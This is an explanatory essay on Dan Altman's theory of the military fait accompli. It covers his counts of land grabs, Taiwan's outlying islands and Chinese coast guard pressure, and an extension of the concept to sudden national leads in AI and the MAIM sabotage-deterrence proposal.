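# Dan Altman's theory of the fait accompli, applied to Taiwan and to sudden gains in advanced AI

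## What is a fait accompli, and how often do states gain territory by one?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a gain that one side takes without asking, leaving the other to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, gave the old diplomatic term a strict definition and counted how often states have used the tactic to take land from one another since the end of the First World War. He began this work in his doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published his central count in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2017, and followed with a book, *Taking Territory*, in 2026. His main finding is that states gain territory from adversaries much more often by seizing a small piece than by threatening war until the adversary hands it over.

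Altman argued in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) that many crises between states are better understood as contests over unilateral moves. Scholars have usually described them as contests in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight, and the more convincing side gets its way. In Altman's account, the challenger, the side that wants to change the status quo, looks for something it can take by itself. The defender, the side that would lose from the change, sets red lines by saying or implying that it will respond if the challenger crosses certain limits.

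### The robber and the wallet

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the fait accompli with the example of an armed robber who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

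Altman gives a historical example of each strategy. Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in August 1990. Its army overran the whole country in about two days and left no Kuwaiti force there to dispute the result. Germany used coercion to get the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. Hitler threatened war, Britain and France agreed to the transfer at Munich, and the Czechoslovak government gave up the region without a battle.

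Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was a fait accompli. Soldiers without insignia occupied public buildings and surrounded Ukrainian bases, and Russia declared the peninsula annexed within weeks. Russia could instead have tried to defeat the Ukrainian army and dictate terms, or demanded the peninsula and threatened to attack. It was betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to recover Crimea, and neither did.

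By Altman's definition, a challenger carries out a fait accompli when it imposes a limited gain without permission, hoping that the adversary will relent and not escalate. Each part of this excludes something:

- The gain has to be limited. A state that faces the loss of everything has no reason to hold back, so the tactic works only for modest aims.
- The challenger takes the gain. It does not receive it as a concession, as it would under coercion, and so it needs no credible threat to get hold of the territory in the first place.
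- The challenger wants to avoid a war. In brute force the point is to win one, and the adversary ends up disabled or destroyed. After a fait accompli the adversary can still fight, and everything depends on whether it chooses to.

Once the challenger holds the territory, credibility matters again, because the challenger has to deter the other side from taking it back. A fait accompli therefore usually ends in an ordinary deterrence problem with the roles reversed.

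A simplified calculation, not Altman's own, shows why the gain has to be small. Suppose the defender values the lost piece at *V*, would recover it by force with probability *p*, and expects losses of *C* from fighting. It is better off letting the piece go when *pV* is less than *C*. Taking more land raises *V*, and at some point the defender will fight. Suppose the challenger puts the chance of a fight at *q*, the value of an uncontested gain at *G*, and its own net loss from a fight at *L*. Seizing the land is worthwhile for the challenger when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If *L* is three times *G*, the challenger should move only when it thinks the chance of a fight is below 25%.

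Neither side knows the other's numbers, so Altman puts calculated risk at the centre of the concept. For the same reason, he thinks a state can deter invasion well and still deter small seizures poorly. A government's promise to fight for its capital is more credible than the same promise about an uninhabited ridge. By Altman's count in 2018, nuclear-armed states had fought each other twice, both times over small, remote territory. China and the Soviet Union clashed in 1969 over Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an island in a border river, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 over the heights around Kargil in Kashmir.

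### The 2017 count

To find out how common the tactic is, Altman chose an observable indicator for each strategy. He used attempts to conquer entire states for brute force, cessions of territory made under threat for coercion, and what he calls land grabs for the fait accompli. A land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. The definition excludes raids and patrols that cross a border and return, as well as campaigns to conquer a whole country.

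Altman's numbers also leave out faits accomplis that gain something other than land. A commentary in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which security scholars commonly cite as a fait accompli. Egypt took control of the canal company in one move, without threatening anyone first.

Altman counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats in that period that led a state to cede territory. These totals appear in PoliSciData's *States Win Territory by Fait Accompli, Not Coercive Threats*, an entry in a catalogue of political science datasets.

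A land grab is still a bet, and the Falklands are the best-known case of one going wrong. Argentina, then under a military junta, landed troops on the British-held islands in April 1982 and quickly overwhelmed the small garrison of marines. Britain sent a fleet across the Atlantic and retook the islands in June, after a war that killed about 900 people. The seizure had many of the features that ought to have made it safe: the islands were far from Britain and had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. In the terms used above, the junta seems to have put *q* far too low. (It was also unusual, since by Altman's reckoning it is the only seizure of an island since 1918 that led to a war.)

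The comparison with coercion is uneven. It includes every land grab, whether or not the challenger kept the land, but includes a threat only if it produced a cession. A fairer comparison would count only the land grabs that challengers kept. The totals do not give that number, but coercion would have succeeded as often only if 99 of the 112 land grabs had failed.

Even that comparison would not show that the fait accompli has a higher success rate than coercion, although readers have sometimes drawn that conclusion from the same data. The War on the Rocks commentary described it as more successful than attempts at coercion. Testing that claim would require knowing how many territorial threats failed. If states had made only fifteen threats in a century and thirteen had worked, coercion would be the rarer route to land and also the more reliable one. Altman's argument does not need a success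 rate because it concerns how territory actually changes hands, and the number of gains is the right measure of that.

Intent is harder to account for, because whether a seizure is a fait accompli depends on what the challenger hoped the other side would do, and governments seldom leave a candid record of that. Altman uses the size of the target as a proxy for intent, and presents this as a starting point. The proxy will misclassify some cases. A government may seize a border district fully expecting a war, or as the opening move of a larger one. Faits accomplis and coercion also overlap in practice, because troops already occupying a piece of land can greatly strengthen a threat. The published count of coercion covers publicly declared threats, so it could miss a cession that followed a private warning. These errors would have to be numerous, and nearly all in one direction, for coercion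 to be the more common way of gaining territory.

### Why threats yield so little land

Altman points to two differences between coercion and the fait accompli that would help produce this pattern. Coercion requires the victim to believe the threat, and a threat of war over a few square kilometres is hard to believe. A challenger that simply moves in doesn't need the victim to believe a threat first. It can also surprise the defender, whereas an ultimatum gives the defender time to send troops to the disputed area.

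Bargaining theory offers two more reasons. First, a government that gives in to one demand may expect another. Czechoslovakia surrendered the Sudetenland in the autumn of 1938, and German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Second, a leader who hands over land does so publicly and has to answer for it at home, while one who loses land to a surprise seizure can keep protesting and refuse to recognise the loss, without going to war or signing the land away.

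These explanations differ in whether they imply a change over time. Surprise was as useful in 1930 as in 1980. But as major war grew more destructive and less common, a threat to start one over a border strip would have become much less credible, while a quiet occupation would have remained as effective as before. The memory of Munich may also have made governments after 1945 less willing to believe that any demand would be the last. These observations don't test the explanations, and all four can operate at once.

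In *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), Ahmer Tarar, a political scientist who builds mathematical models of bargaining, asked why a state would seize land when it could negotiate. According to War on the Rocks, which described the article before it appeared, his answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal would leave both sides better off than a fight but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. In a land dispute, a defender may promise concessions next year and withdraw the promise once its army is stronger, or a challenger may promise to respect a compromise line and later cross it because nothing stops it. Holding the land makes the challenger less dependent on such promises.

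A commitment problem explains why talks can fail even when both governments fully understand the situation. It explains much less about which pieces of land they will fight over, and Altman's earlier and later work is more useful for that question.

### Grey areas

In his dissertation, Altman argued that challengers look for weaknesses in the defender's red lines. He identified four kinds, all of them essentially grey areas, meaning places or actions where it is unclear whether the line has been crossed. The two geographical forms that matter for land grabs are islands between the core territories of two states and ill-defined borders, where each side can sincerely believe it is on its own soil. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted one of these two kinds of grey area.

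A defender can more easily accept a loss when it is unclear who owns the land. If a neighbour's troops march into an undisputed town, the defender's public and its allies know what has happened, and doing nothing looks like surrender. If the troops set up a post on a ridge that two old maps assign to different countries, the defender can let the matter go with less damage to its reputation, and its allies have an excuse to stay out. Altman found that grey areas made faits accomplis more effective at producing a gain without a war, and therefore more likely to happen. The two-thirds figure alone would not establish this, because disputed land tends to be ambiguous anyway, so one also has to know how many grey areas nobody seized.

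Altman tested the broader idea on two crises with much higher stakes than control of a ridge: the Berlin Blockade of 1948–1949 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western half of the city, which hurt the Western powers without firing on them. They responded by flying in supplies. Moscow then had to decide whether to shoot down unarmed aircraft, and it chose not to. Each government looked for a move that would gain ground and leave the other to fire the first shot. Altman calls this "advancing without attacking", and the term covers the defender's moves as well as the challenger's.

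### Conquest after 1945

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used a new and fuller list of conquest attempts to dispute what many scholars believe about how far conquest has declined and why. They hold that it fell sharply after 1945 and virtually stopped after 1975 because states came to accept a territorial integrity norm, a shared rule that nobody may change borders by force.

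Altman agrees that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but finds that attempts to conquer parts of states did not. The order of events changed most. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then set out to occupy large territories. Today it more often seizes a small region first and then tries to avoid war. Challengers also increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

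The two explanations for the change in conquest predict different patterns. If states refrained from conquest because they thought it wrong, they should have given up small seizures along with large ones, since the rule makes no exception for empty islands, whereas fear of war should have stopped only the seizures likely to cause one. Altman finds that seizures of small territories with these low-risk features have not declined, which fits the second explanation. He concludes that the effective constraint is on aggression that risks war, and that the change in conquest is a symptom of war's decline, not its cause.

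How much conquest has persisted is debatable. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, so there are many more borders across which states could seize land, and a steady number of seizures would mean a falling rate per border. A defender of the norm against conquest could also argue that the norm makes large conquests likely to provoke a war, by rallying outsiders to the victim as they rallied to Kuwait. In that case, it is hard to separate fear of war from respect for the norm. But the persistence of small seizures is hard to reconcile with the claim that conquest was virtually over by 1975.

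Crimea is the best-known example of a fait accompli, and Altman cites it too, but it is among the least typical. It had about two million people and Ukrainian military bases, and Russia had recognised it as part of Ukraine. Most land grabs since 1945 have been much smaller.

### Why gamble for so little?

Suppose, for illustration, that one land grab in three leads to war. By the simple arithmetic above, a seizure is then worthwhile only if the challenger's losses in a war would be less than twice the value of the gain, and few uninhabited ridges are valuable enough to meet that condition. Some challengers no doubt misjudged the risk or faced better odds. They may also have wanted something other than the land.

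In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) examine conquest attempts since 1945 and find that the material value of the territory, or the presence of ethnic kin on it, largely fails to explain which disputes escalated. They argue that the people responsible more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and they trace many of the attempts to career incentives within the armed forces. An officer who plants the flag on a contested hill may win promotion or a start in politics, while the whole country bears the risk of war. This incentive is stronger in countries where the military has more political power.

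*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, places the motive higher up, with national leaders. It finds in statistical tests that growing domestic turbulence leads to land grabs. It also finds that leaders who face a high risk of overthrow and are poorly informed about the other side make worse seizures, with a greater danger of escalation. The two accounts are hard to separate in the Falklands, one of its cases, because the officers were the government and the government was in trouble at home. A territory's value may therefore be a poor guide for defenders trying to predict whether someone will try to take it.

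*Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, a broader category than the 112 land grabs. The podcast publisher New Books Network (2026), in its summary *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*, describes the fait accompli as now the main form of conquest and says miscalculated ones started many of the wars since 1945. The book still emphasizes motives such as image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions.

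The sharpest dispute over Altman's concept has been about how other people use it. Writing in War on the Rocks in November 2020, Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, praised the concept but argued that American defence planners were misapplying it to large-scale conquest. He saw little evidence that adversaries planned faits accomplis of that kind against the United States, and doubted that the strategy would serve their aims. He also thought that a large conquest would be much easier and cheaper to deter than the small seizures that actually occur. Altman was more worried, and in 2018 he judged that a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli was probably the most likely path to war with either country. Both agree, however, that an invasion that must destroy the defender's army to succeed is brute force, not a fait accompli, even if it takes only three days.

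## Could China take Taiwan or its outlying islands by fait accompli?

China could use a fait accompli to take one of the small islands that Taiwan governs near the Chinese coast or in the South China Sea. Invading Taiwan itself would not be a fait accompli, at least against Taiwan, because it would threaten everything the Taiwanese government has. China would have to defeat Taiwan's army, which would make the invasion an act of brute force.

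An invasion could still be a fait accompli toward the United States. Altman makes this distinction in a footnote on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The attack was brute force against Kuwait, but it could count as a fait accompli toward the United States, which had to accept the result or go to war to reverse it, as it did in January 1991. The Pentagon seems to use the term in this sense. In interim guidance in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it a priority to deny China a fait accompli against Taiwan.

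### Taking all of Taiwan

China would have to take Taiwan quickly to present the United States with a fait accompli. Taiwan has about 23 million people and lies some 80 miles from the mainland. *Taiwan Strait Crises*, a 2023 Asia Society paper on island seizures, lists the crossing, the likelihood of American intervention and the prospect of heavy sanctions among the obstacles. If Taiwan were still fighting when American forces arrived, they would be helping to defend the island rather than trying to reverse a conquest. China's ability to achieve a fait accompli therefore depends largely on how long Taiwan can hold out by itself.

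China is also preparing for the American response. Brookings (2026) describes China's growing stock of precision missiles, meant to keep US forces away and damage their bases in the region, and its new ships and floating piers for landing troops.

Nobody knows whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and American polls conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025) reports a survey in which 60% would support committing US forces. The Atlantic Council cites another in which 43% supported sending troops and 51% opposed it. In an April 2026 poll in Taiwan, covered in The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026), 57% did not believe that American troops would come. Global Taiwan Institute's *China's Next Target in the South China Sea* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying, after his May 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, that he was not looking to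 travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. Such remarks matter even if a president would intervene, because China would act on its own estimate of the risk.

### Altman's island scenario

In his 2018 briefing, Altman noted that the usual scenarios for Taiwan are invasion, blockade and coercive bombing. He thought the list should also include a fait accompli, either against Itu Aba in the South China Sea or against Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups just off the Chinese coast. For China's island disputes in general, he called an "island grab" the first scenario to plan for. He thought Beijing was unlikely to issue an ultimatum, and that an ultimatum would be less likely to work.

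Altman counted 36 island grabs from 1918 to 2018, 28 of them unique. Only the Falklands seizure led to a war, and no third party fired a shot to defend a victim. The wider list of conquest attempts in his 2026 book runs to 2024.

By the previous section's arithmetic, if one seizure in 36 leads to war, seizing an island is worthwhile whenever the challenger would lose less in a war than 35 times the island's value. But governments chose those 36 targets, presumably because they looked safe, and few of the victims are likely to have had a protector as strong as the United States. Thirty-six cases are also a small sample for judging whether third parties will fight. If outsiders had an 8% chance of fighting in each case, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that they fought in none of the 36.

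But the United States has stood aside before. In January 1974, China took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam after a brief naval battle. The US Navy did not intervene, even though the United States was still arming and financing South Vietnam.

Taiwan's outlying islands differ a good deal as targets. The population figures here come from Asia Society's profiles.

| Islands | Population and defenders | What China would have to consider |
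|---|---|---|
| Kinmen | About 60,000 civilians and 5,000 troops | Tunnels in hard granite, and probably heavy casualties |
| Wuchiu | Fewer than 400 civilians, several hundred soldiers | Little military value and a low profile in Taiwan |
| Matsu | About 12,000 civilians | Scattered islands, many of them empty |
| Pratas | No civilians; coast guards and reportedly 500 marines | Flat and sandy, so easier to take than to hold |
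| Itu Aba | A garrison similar to that on Pratas | Vietnam and the Philippines also claim it |
| Penghu | More than 100,000 civilians and 8,000 troops | Close to Taiwan, which might see an invasion coming |

### A landing in the Matsu Islands

Seizing an uninhabited islet in the Matsu group would probably fit Altman's definition most closely. The group lies about 10 km off the Chinese city of Fuzhou and roughly 190 km from Taiwan. If Chinese troops landed on one of these islets at night and started putting up shelters, Taiwan would have lost a small piece of territory without anyone being killed.

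The rock itself is worth little to China, but Asia Society thinks seizing it would give China practice in landing and supplying troops, a place to gather information, and a chance to see how Taiwan reacts. China could then pressure the inhabited islands nearby, starting with harassment by fishing militia and going as far as a blockade. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2023), garrisons on Taiwan's outer islands can watch the harbours where an invasion fleet would assemble. A Chinese foothold would make it harder for them to monitor those harbours.

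Taiwan could send soldiers to remove the intruders, but it would then be the side that fired first, over an islet it had never used. It could also protest and leave them there. Altman suggested another response for Japan. If China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, Japanese troops could occupy the smaller islands that were still vacant. Taiwan could try the same in Matsu. This would not get the lost islet back, but it would make the next landing more dangerous.

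The United States has never promised to defend Matsu. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 defines Taiwan as the main island and Penghu, and leaves out Matsu and Kinmen. If China seized Matsu, Washington could impose sanctions, sell Taiwan more weapons or send more forces to the region. Asia Society doubts that Washington could win support at home for a full trade embargo even over an empty islet in Penghu, which the act does cover. Support for an embargo over Matsu would be even harder to win.

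Taiwan would have difficulty reversing the seizure. China could reinforce the islet within hours from a coast lined with missiles and aircraft, while Taiwan's ships would have to cross the strait. Taiwan also administers Matsu as part of its own nominal Fujian Province, which helps China describe the landing as an internal matter. Some Taiwanese supporters of independence consider the islands an awkward tie to the mainland. A defender lets a seizure stand when it values the territory very little, has a low chance of recovering it and could lose a great deal in the attempt, and Taiwan would meet all three conditions.

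### Kinmen without a landing

An assault on Kinmen would look quite different. Its defenders repelled a Chinese landing in 1949 and held out under years of shelling, and many Taiwanese know that history. Sperzel, Shats and Turek (2024), in *Exploring a PRC Short-of-War Coercion Campaign to Seize Taiwan’s Kinmen Islands*, described how China might get the islands without one:

1. The Chinese coast guard patrols Kinmen's waters almost daily and detains some Taiwanese boats.
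2. China tests Taiwan's military with drone flights, and its coast guard boards vessels closer to the islands.
3. After an accident at sea, which China may have arranged, its coast guard declares a "quarantine". It searches ships, turns back most Taiwanese government vessels and isolates Kinmen further with a no-fly zone and damage to its undersea cables.
4. Kinmen's county government begs Taipei to end the crisis. Taiwan agrees to demilitarise the islands, and Chinese officials arrive to supervise and then stay.

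This is mainly coercion, because China needs Taipei to agree at the end and makes life on Kinmen worse until it does. The earlier moves are closer to faits accomplis. When Chinese ships close a stretch of water, Taiwan has to use force or accept the closure, much as the Western powers had to find a way to respond to the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

The plan depends on Taiwan's cooperation, so it could fail in ways that a landing could not. Residents might hold out, supply ships might get through, or Taipei might refuse. A strict quarantine would also hurt Xiamen, the large Chinese port nearby. Sperzel and colleagues present the sequence as the best case for Beijing, not a forecast. They thought it possible within six months of August 2024, but two years later Taiwan still governed and garrisoned the islands.

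China's main gain from taking Kinmen would be psychological. Taiwan has not lost territory to China since 1955, when Chinese troops stormed the Yijiangshan Islands and Taiwan, with American help, evacuated the nearby Dachen Islands. Sperzel and colleagues expect that losing Kinmen without a fight would damage Taiwanese people's confidence in their government and in the United States.

### Why China might leave the islands alone

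Beijing may prefer Taiwan to keep Kinmen and Matsu. They are the part of Taiwan's territory that both sides agree is historically part of Fujian, so Taipei retains a formal link to the mainland as long as it governs them. A Taipei Times (2024) opinion piece argues on these grounds that China is unlikely to provoke a crisis in which Taiwan might have to hand over either. Taiwan's control of Itu Aba is also useful to Beijing. China bases part of its claim to the South China Sea on Taiwan's long presence there, and would lose a rare partner in that argument if it evicted Taiwan.

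Seizing an islet would gain China very little land, and it would also make any later invasion of Taiwan harder by giving warning. Taiwan would have time to buy weapons, lengthen military service and disperse its forces. Washington might respond by sending troops or promising more clearly to defend the main island.

This is a good argument against an island grab as the first step of an invasion, but it's weaker against one done for show. Altman and Lee found that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, so an island's low material value is a poor guarantee of its safety. Chinese leaders may also believe that Taiwan and the United States will draw closer whatever China does, in which case seizing an island would do little further damage to their position. They might also want to distract the public from a slowing economy. Asia Society notes that Beijing became more cautious abroad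 after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. But it warns that Xi's incentives to act may be growing, because people in China now expect higher living standards and get their news from more nationalistic media.

### Would a tripwire deter a seizure?

Altman thinks the best tool against faits accomplis is often a tripwire, a small force that a challenger must attack to advance. His precedent is West Berlin, where about 12,000 Western soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that the soldiers protected the city anyway, because their deaths would have forced their governments to fight.

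Altman himself has reservations about sending troops. Doing so can provoke the other side, and can itself be a fait accompli. He also warned that allied forces might not be enough to deter China, and that American forces might not be worth the risks and costs.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, dispute the basic logic. They point out that the killing of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led to withdrawal and not to a wider war. A challenger may also expect to seize the territory so fast, and fortify it so well, that an angry protector decides against a counterattack. They contrast Korea in 1949, when a substantial American force was present and the North did not attack, with 1950, when only a small one remained and the North invaded. On Berlin, they cite archives in which Soviet and East German leaders never discussed invading the western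 half of the city, and conclude that the garrison had no planned attack to deter. (Leaders may also fail to plan what they already consider hopeless, so the archives don't quite settle the matter.)

Survey evidence also suggests that Schelling was too confident. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) reports two experiments that asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on US troops stationed abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to want revenge more than to protect their country's reputation. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues the opposite, that nationalism makes it hard for a government to back down once its soldiers are in the attacker's path. Surveys cannot reproduce the public mood after a real attack, but they make it hard to assume that a few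 deaths would commit the United States to war with China.

Most of this dispute concerns third parties. Taiwan's own soldiers would serve a simpler purpose on an empty islet in Matsu, because China could no longer take it without shooting at someone. They might not bring in the United States, but they would remove the chance of a bloodless seizure that makes the islet attractive. American troops on Kinmen would be a tripwire meant to bring in the United States, but Washington could withdraw them when the situation became dangerous, as it quietly does in the quarantine scenario.

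Taiwan could also make the islands less useful to capture. Asia Society recommends that Taiwan make credible plans to destroy important infrastructure, such as an airstrip, if an island falls, and that it tell China about these plans in advance.

### Coast guard pressure in 2026

China has so far increased its presence around the islands without landing on them. By late May 2026, Chinese coast guard ships had entered the restricted waters around Pratas six times that year, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. One of these entries led to a standoff of more than 30 hours, in which the Chinese crew claimed sovereignty over the island by radio. In January, a Chinese reconnaissance drone flew over Pratas, out of range of the island's air defences.

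In June 2026, China began its first continuous coast guard patrols east of Taiwan. The Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes “Law Enforcement” East of Taiwan* (2026) reports that replacement ships arrived in July and August, and that Chinese officials radioed cargo vessels to ask where they were going. The institute thinks China may be testing whether shipping companies would obey a future quarantine.

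The patrols are closer to a fait accompli than to coercion. China is gradually taking authority over the water without waiting for Taiwan to concede it, and Taiwan has to decide whether any single patrol is worth a fight. Colas, who wrote the Army War College article *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, allows in an interview about it that faits accomplis can be gradual as well as sudden. Altman's count of land grabs would exclude the patrols because nobody has occupied any land.

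Patrols can lead to the seizure of uninhabited territory. In 2012, China used coast guard ships to take control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines. Taiwan's garrisoned islands are harder to take, and the Institute for the Study of War considers it very unlikely that patrols alone would be enough. China would need a quarantine or blockade, which would be coercion rather than a fait accompli and would carry a greater risk of violence. A quarantine of Taiwan's main island would also be coercion, on a much larger scale, if China used it to demand political concessions.

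### The supply of AI chips

Losing Kinmen or Matsu would not directly interrupt the supply of advanced AI chips, because neither has factories that make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including the AI chips Nvidia designs, and has concentrated its production on Taiwan's main island. A seizure of Kinmen or Matsu could still frighten investors and raise insurance rates.

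A blockade of the main island would be far more serious. Finished chips are light and usually leave by air, so China would have to close the airspace as well as the ports to stop exports completely. But a blockade could also stop production, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and chip factories need a constant supply of electricity, chemicals and spare parts. The Institute for the Study of War expects that many cargo ships would stay away if China merely declared no-sailing zones. An invasion could stop production for much longer, and a captured factory would be of limited use to China without foreign equipment and the engineers who run it.

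AI companies could keep using the chips already in their data centres, so the crisis would at first slow the construction of new data centres. The drop in chip supply would depend on how long the crisis lasted, how many chips customers had in stock and how much TSMC's factories abroad, including those in Arizona, could produce without parts and services from Taiwan.

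## Would a state's sudden lead in AI be a fait accompli, and could rivals deter it?

A state that pulled modestly ahead in AI could present its rivals with a fait accompli, leaving them to accept the lead or suffer losses to reverse it. A lead so large that rivals could no longer resist would not be a fait accompli, because a fait accompli leaves the other side able to fight and depends on its choosing not to. Rivals might deter a state from seeking such a lead by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, but only if they could see what it was doing and act in time.

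Altman counts some acts other than seizing land as faits accomplis, such as a government building the next stage of its nuclear programme in defiance of outside pressure. He has not applied the idea to AI, so any comparison with AI is an inference from his definition. Writers on AI deterrence have mostly drawn on nuclear strategy and on the theory of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

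### From nuclear programmes to AI

A state developing nuclear weapons can take a series of limited steps that together leave its rivals unable to use force, even though they could have used it against any of the early steps. In 1994, the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea was producing plutonium, but negotiated instead. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and its arsenal now makes an invasion extremely dangerous. Israel, by contrast, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating.

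A lead in AI resembles a fait accompli in some ways. A government can train a more capable model without asking its rivals' permission or making a credible threat. Surprise helps, since a rival that learns of a breakthrough late has less time to interfere. A state that is ahead in AI would also usually prefer to avoid a war over it.

The requirement that the gain be limited is harder to meet, because many fears about AI concern a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term for the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. While a defender that loses an islet still has its army, a country facing a decisive strategic advantage would have lost the means to resist. If the leading state then disabled its rival's forces, it would be using brute force, and if it demanded concessions by threatening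 to disable them, it would be using coercion.

Ukraine could have attacked Russian troops in Crimea in 2014 but decided against it. A state whose weapons no longer work can't make that choice, so the leading state doesn't need to gamble on its restraint. The two cases may look much alike from the outside, since neither rival fights.

Rivals may also fail to notice a lead in AI. The man in Altman's robbery example knows at once that his wallet is gone, so he can choose whether to accept the loss. A government can't make that choice if it doesn't know it has fallen behind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor observable.

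Land is easier to hold than a lead in AI. A garrison can keep other armies off an island, but owning a better model does not stop another state from training its own or stealing a copy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged that China was only about six months behind the United States over 2022–2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In late 2026, the best openly available Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American models. But a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly.

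The closest match to Altman's concept is probably a single step that rivals can see and have already objected to, such as handing all AI research over to AI systems despite other governments' warnings. The leading state would gain some advantage, and its rivals could still respond.

### When would a rival fight?

The simple calculation used earlier for a defender that has lost land also works here, again as an illustration and not Altman's model. The defender should fight if *px* is greater than *c*, where *p* is its chance of preventing or reversing a rival's lead, *x* is its loss from that lead (on a scale where 1 is the loss of its independence), and *c* is its loss from fighting.

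Let *x* be 0.6 and *c* be 0.1. A defender with an even chance of success expects to save 0.30 at a cost of 0.10, so it fights. If its chance is only one in ten, it expects to save 0.06 at the same cost, so it relents. It fights only if its chance of success is above *c*/*x*, or about 17%.

Now suppose that *p* is 0.5 while the rival is still building its system and will be 0.1 once the system is running. A defender that waits will relent, so it has to act early or not at all, perhaps before it knows whether the project will produce a dangerous lead. If it thinks the chance of such a lead is *r*, attacking at once is worthwhile when 0.30*r* is greater than 0.10, which means when *r* is above one in three. The defender could therefore rationally attack a project that it thought probably would not produce a dangerous lead.

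The defender has more reason to wait when the window closes more slowly. Suppose that waiting would reveal whether the threat was real, and that *p* would fall only to 0.4. If the threat turned out to be real, the defender could still fight later for a net gain of 0.14 (0.24 minus 0.10). It would do better to wait unless *r* was above about 62%.

Between nuclear powers, *c* may be much higher. At *c* = 0.4, the defender relents even if it has a 50% chance of success, and above 0.6 it never fights, however good its chances. But a defender that expected to lose its independence would put *x* at 1. With a 50% chance of success, it would then fight, because it would expect to save 0.50 and lose 0.40. A bid for total dominance could therefore provoke a war even if a modest lead would not.

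Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Faster progress would leave less time for misjudgement, but it would also increase the temptation to strike early by making *p* fall faster, so the arithmetic doesn't show which pace is safer.

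### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to make its owner dominant. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to gain dominance through AI.

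The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM relies on disrupting a rival's project before it succeeds, not on retaliation. The risk of disruption can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. They consider disruption feasible because advanced AI depends on a fragile supply chain and on huge data centres that are hard to bury, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

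Sabotage could itself be a fait accompli, though this too is an inference. The saboteur does limited damage without permission and hopes the victim will not escalate. Which side is the challenger depends on what one considers the status quo. Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence, while RAND researchers they quote call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments today regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

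Much of the dispute over MAIM concerns red lines. Hendrycks's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that a foreign government could not monitor whether this line had been crossed. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend it. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model can do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training.

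He also expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, leaving rivals no obvious moment to intervene. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a rival would have to decide when assistance had become automation. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for ordinary activity. Altman found the same weakness in territorial red lines, where challengers exploit grey areas.

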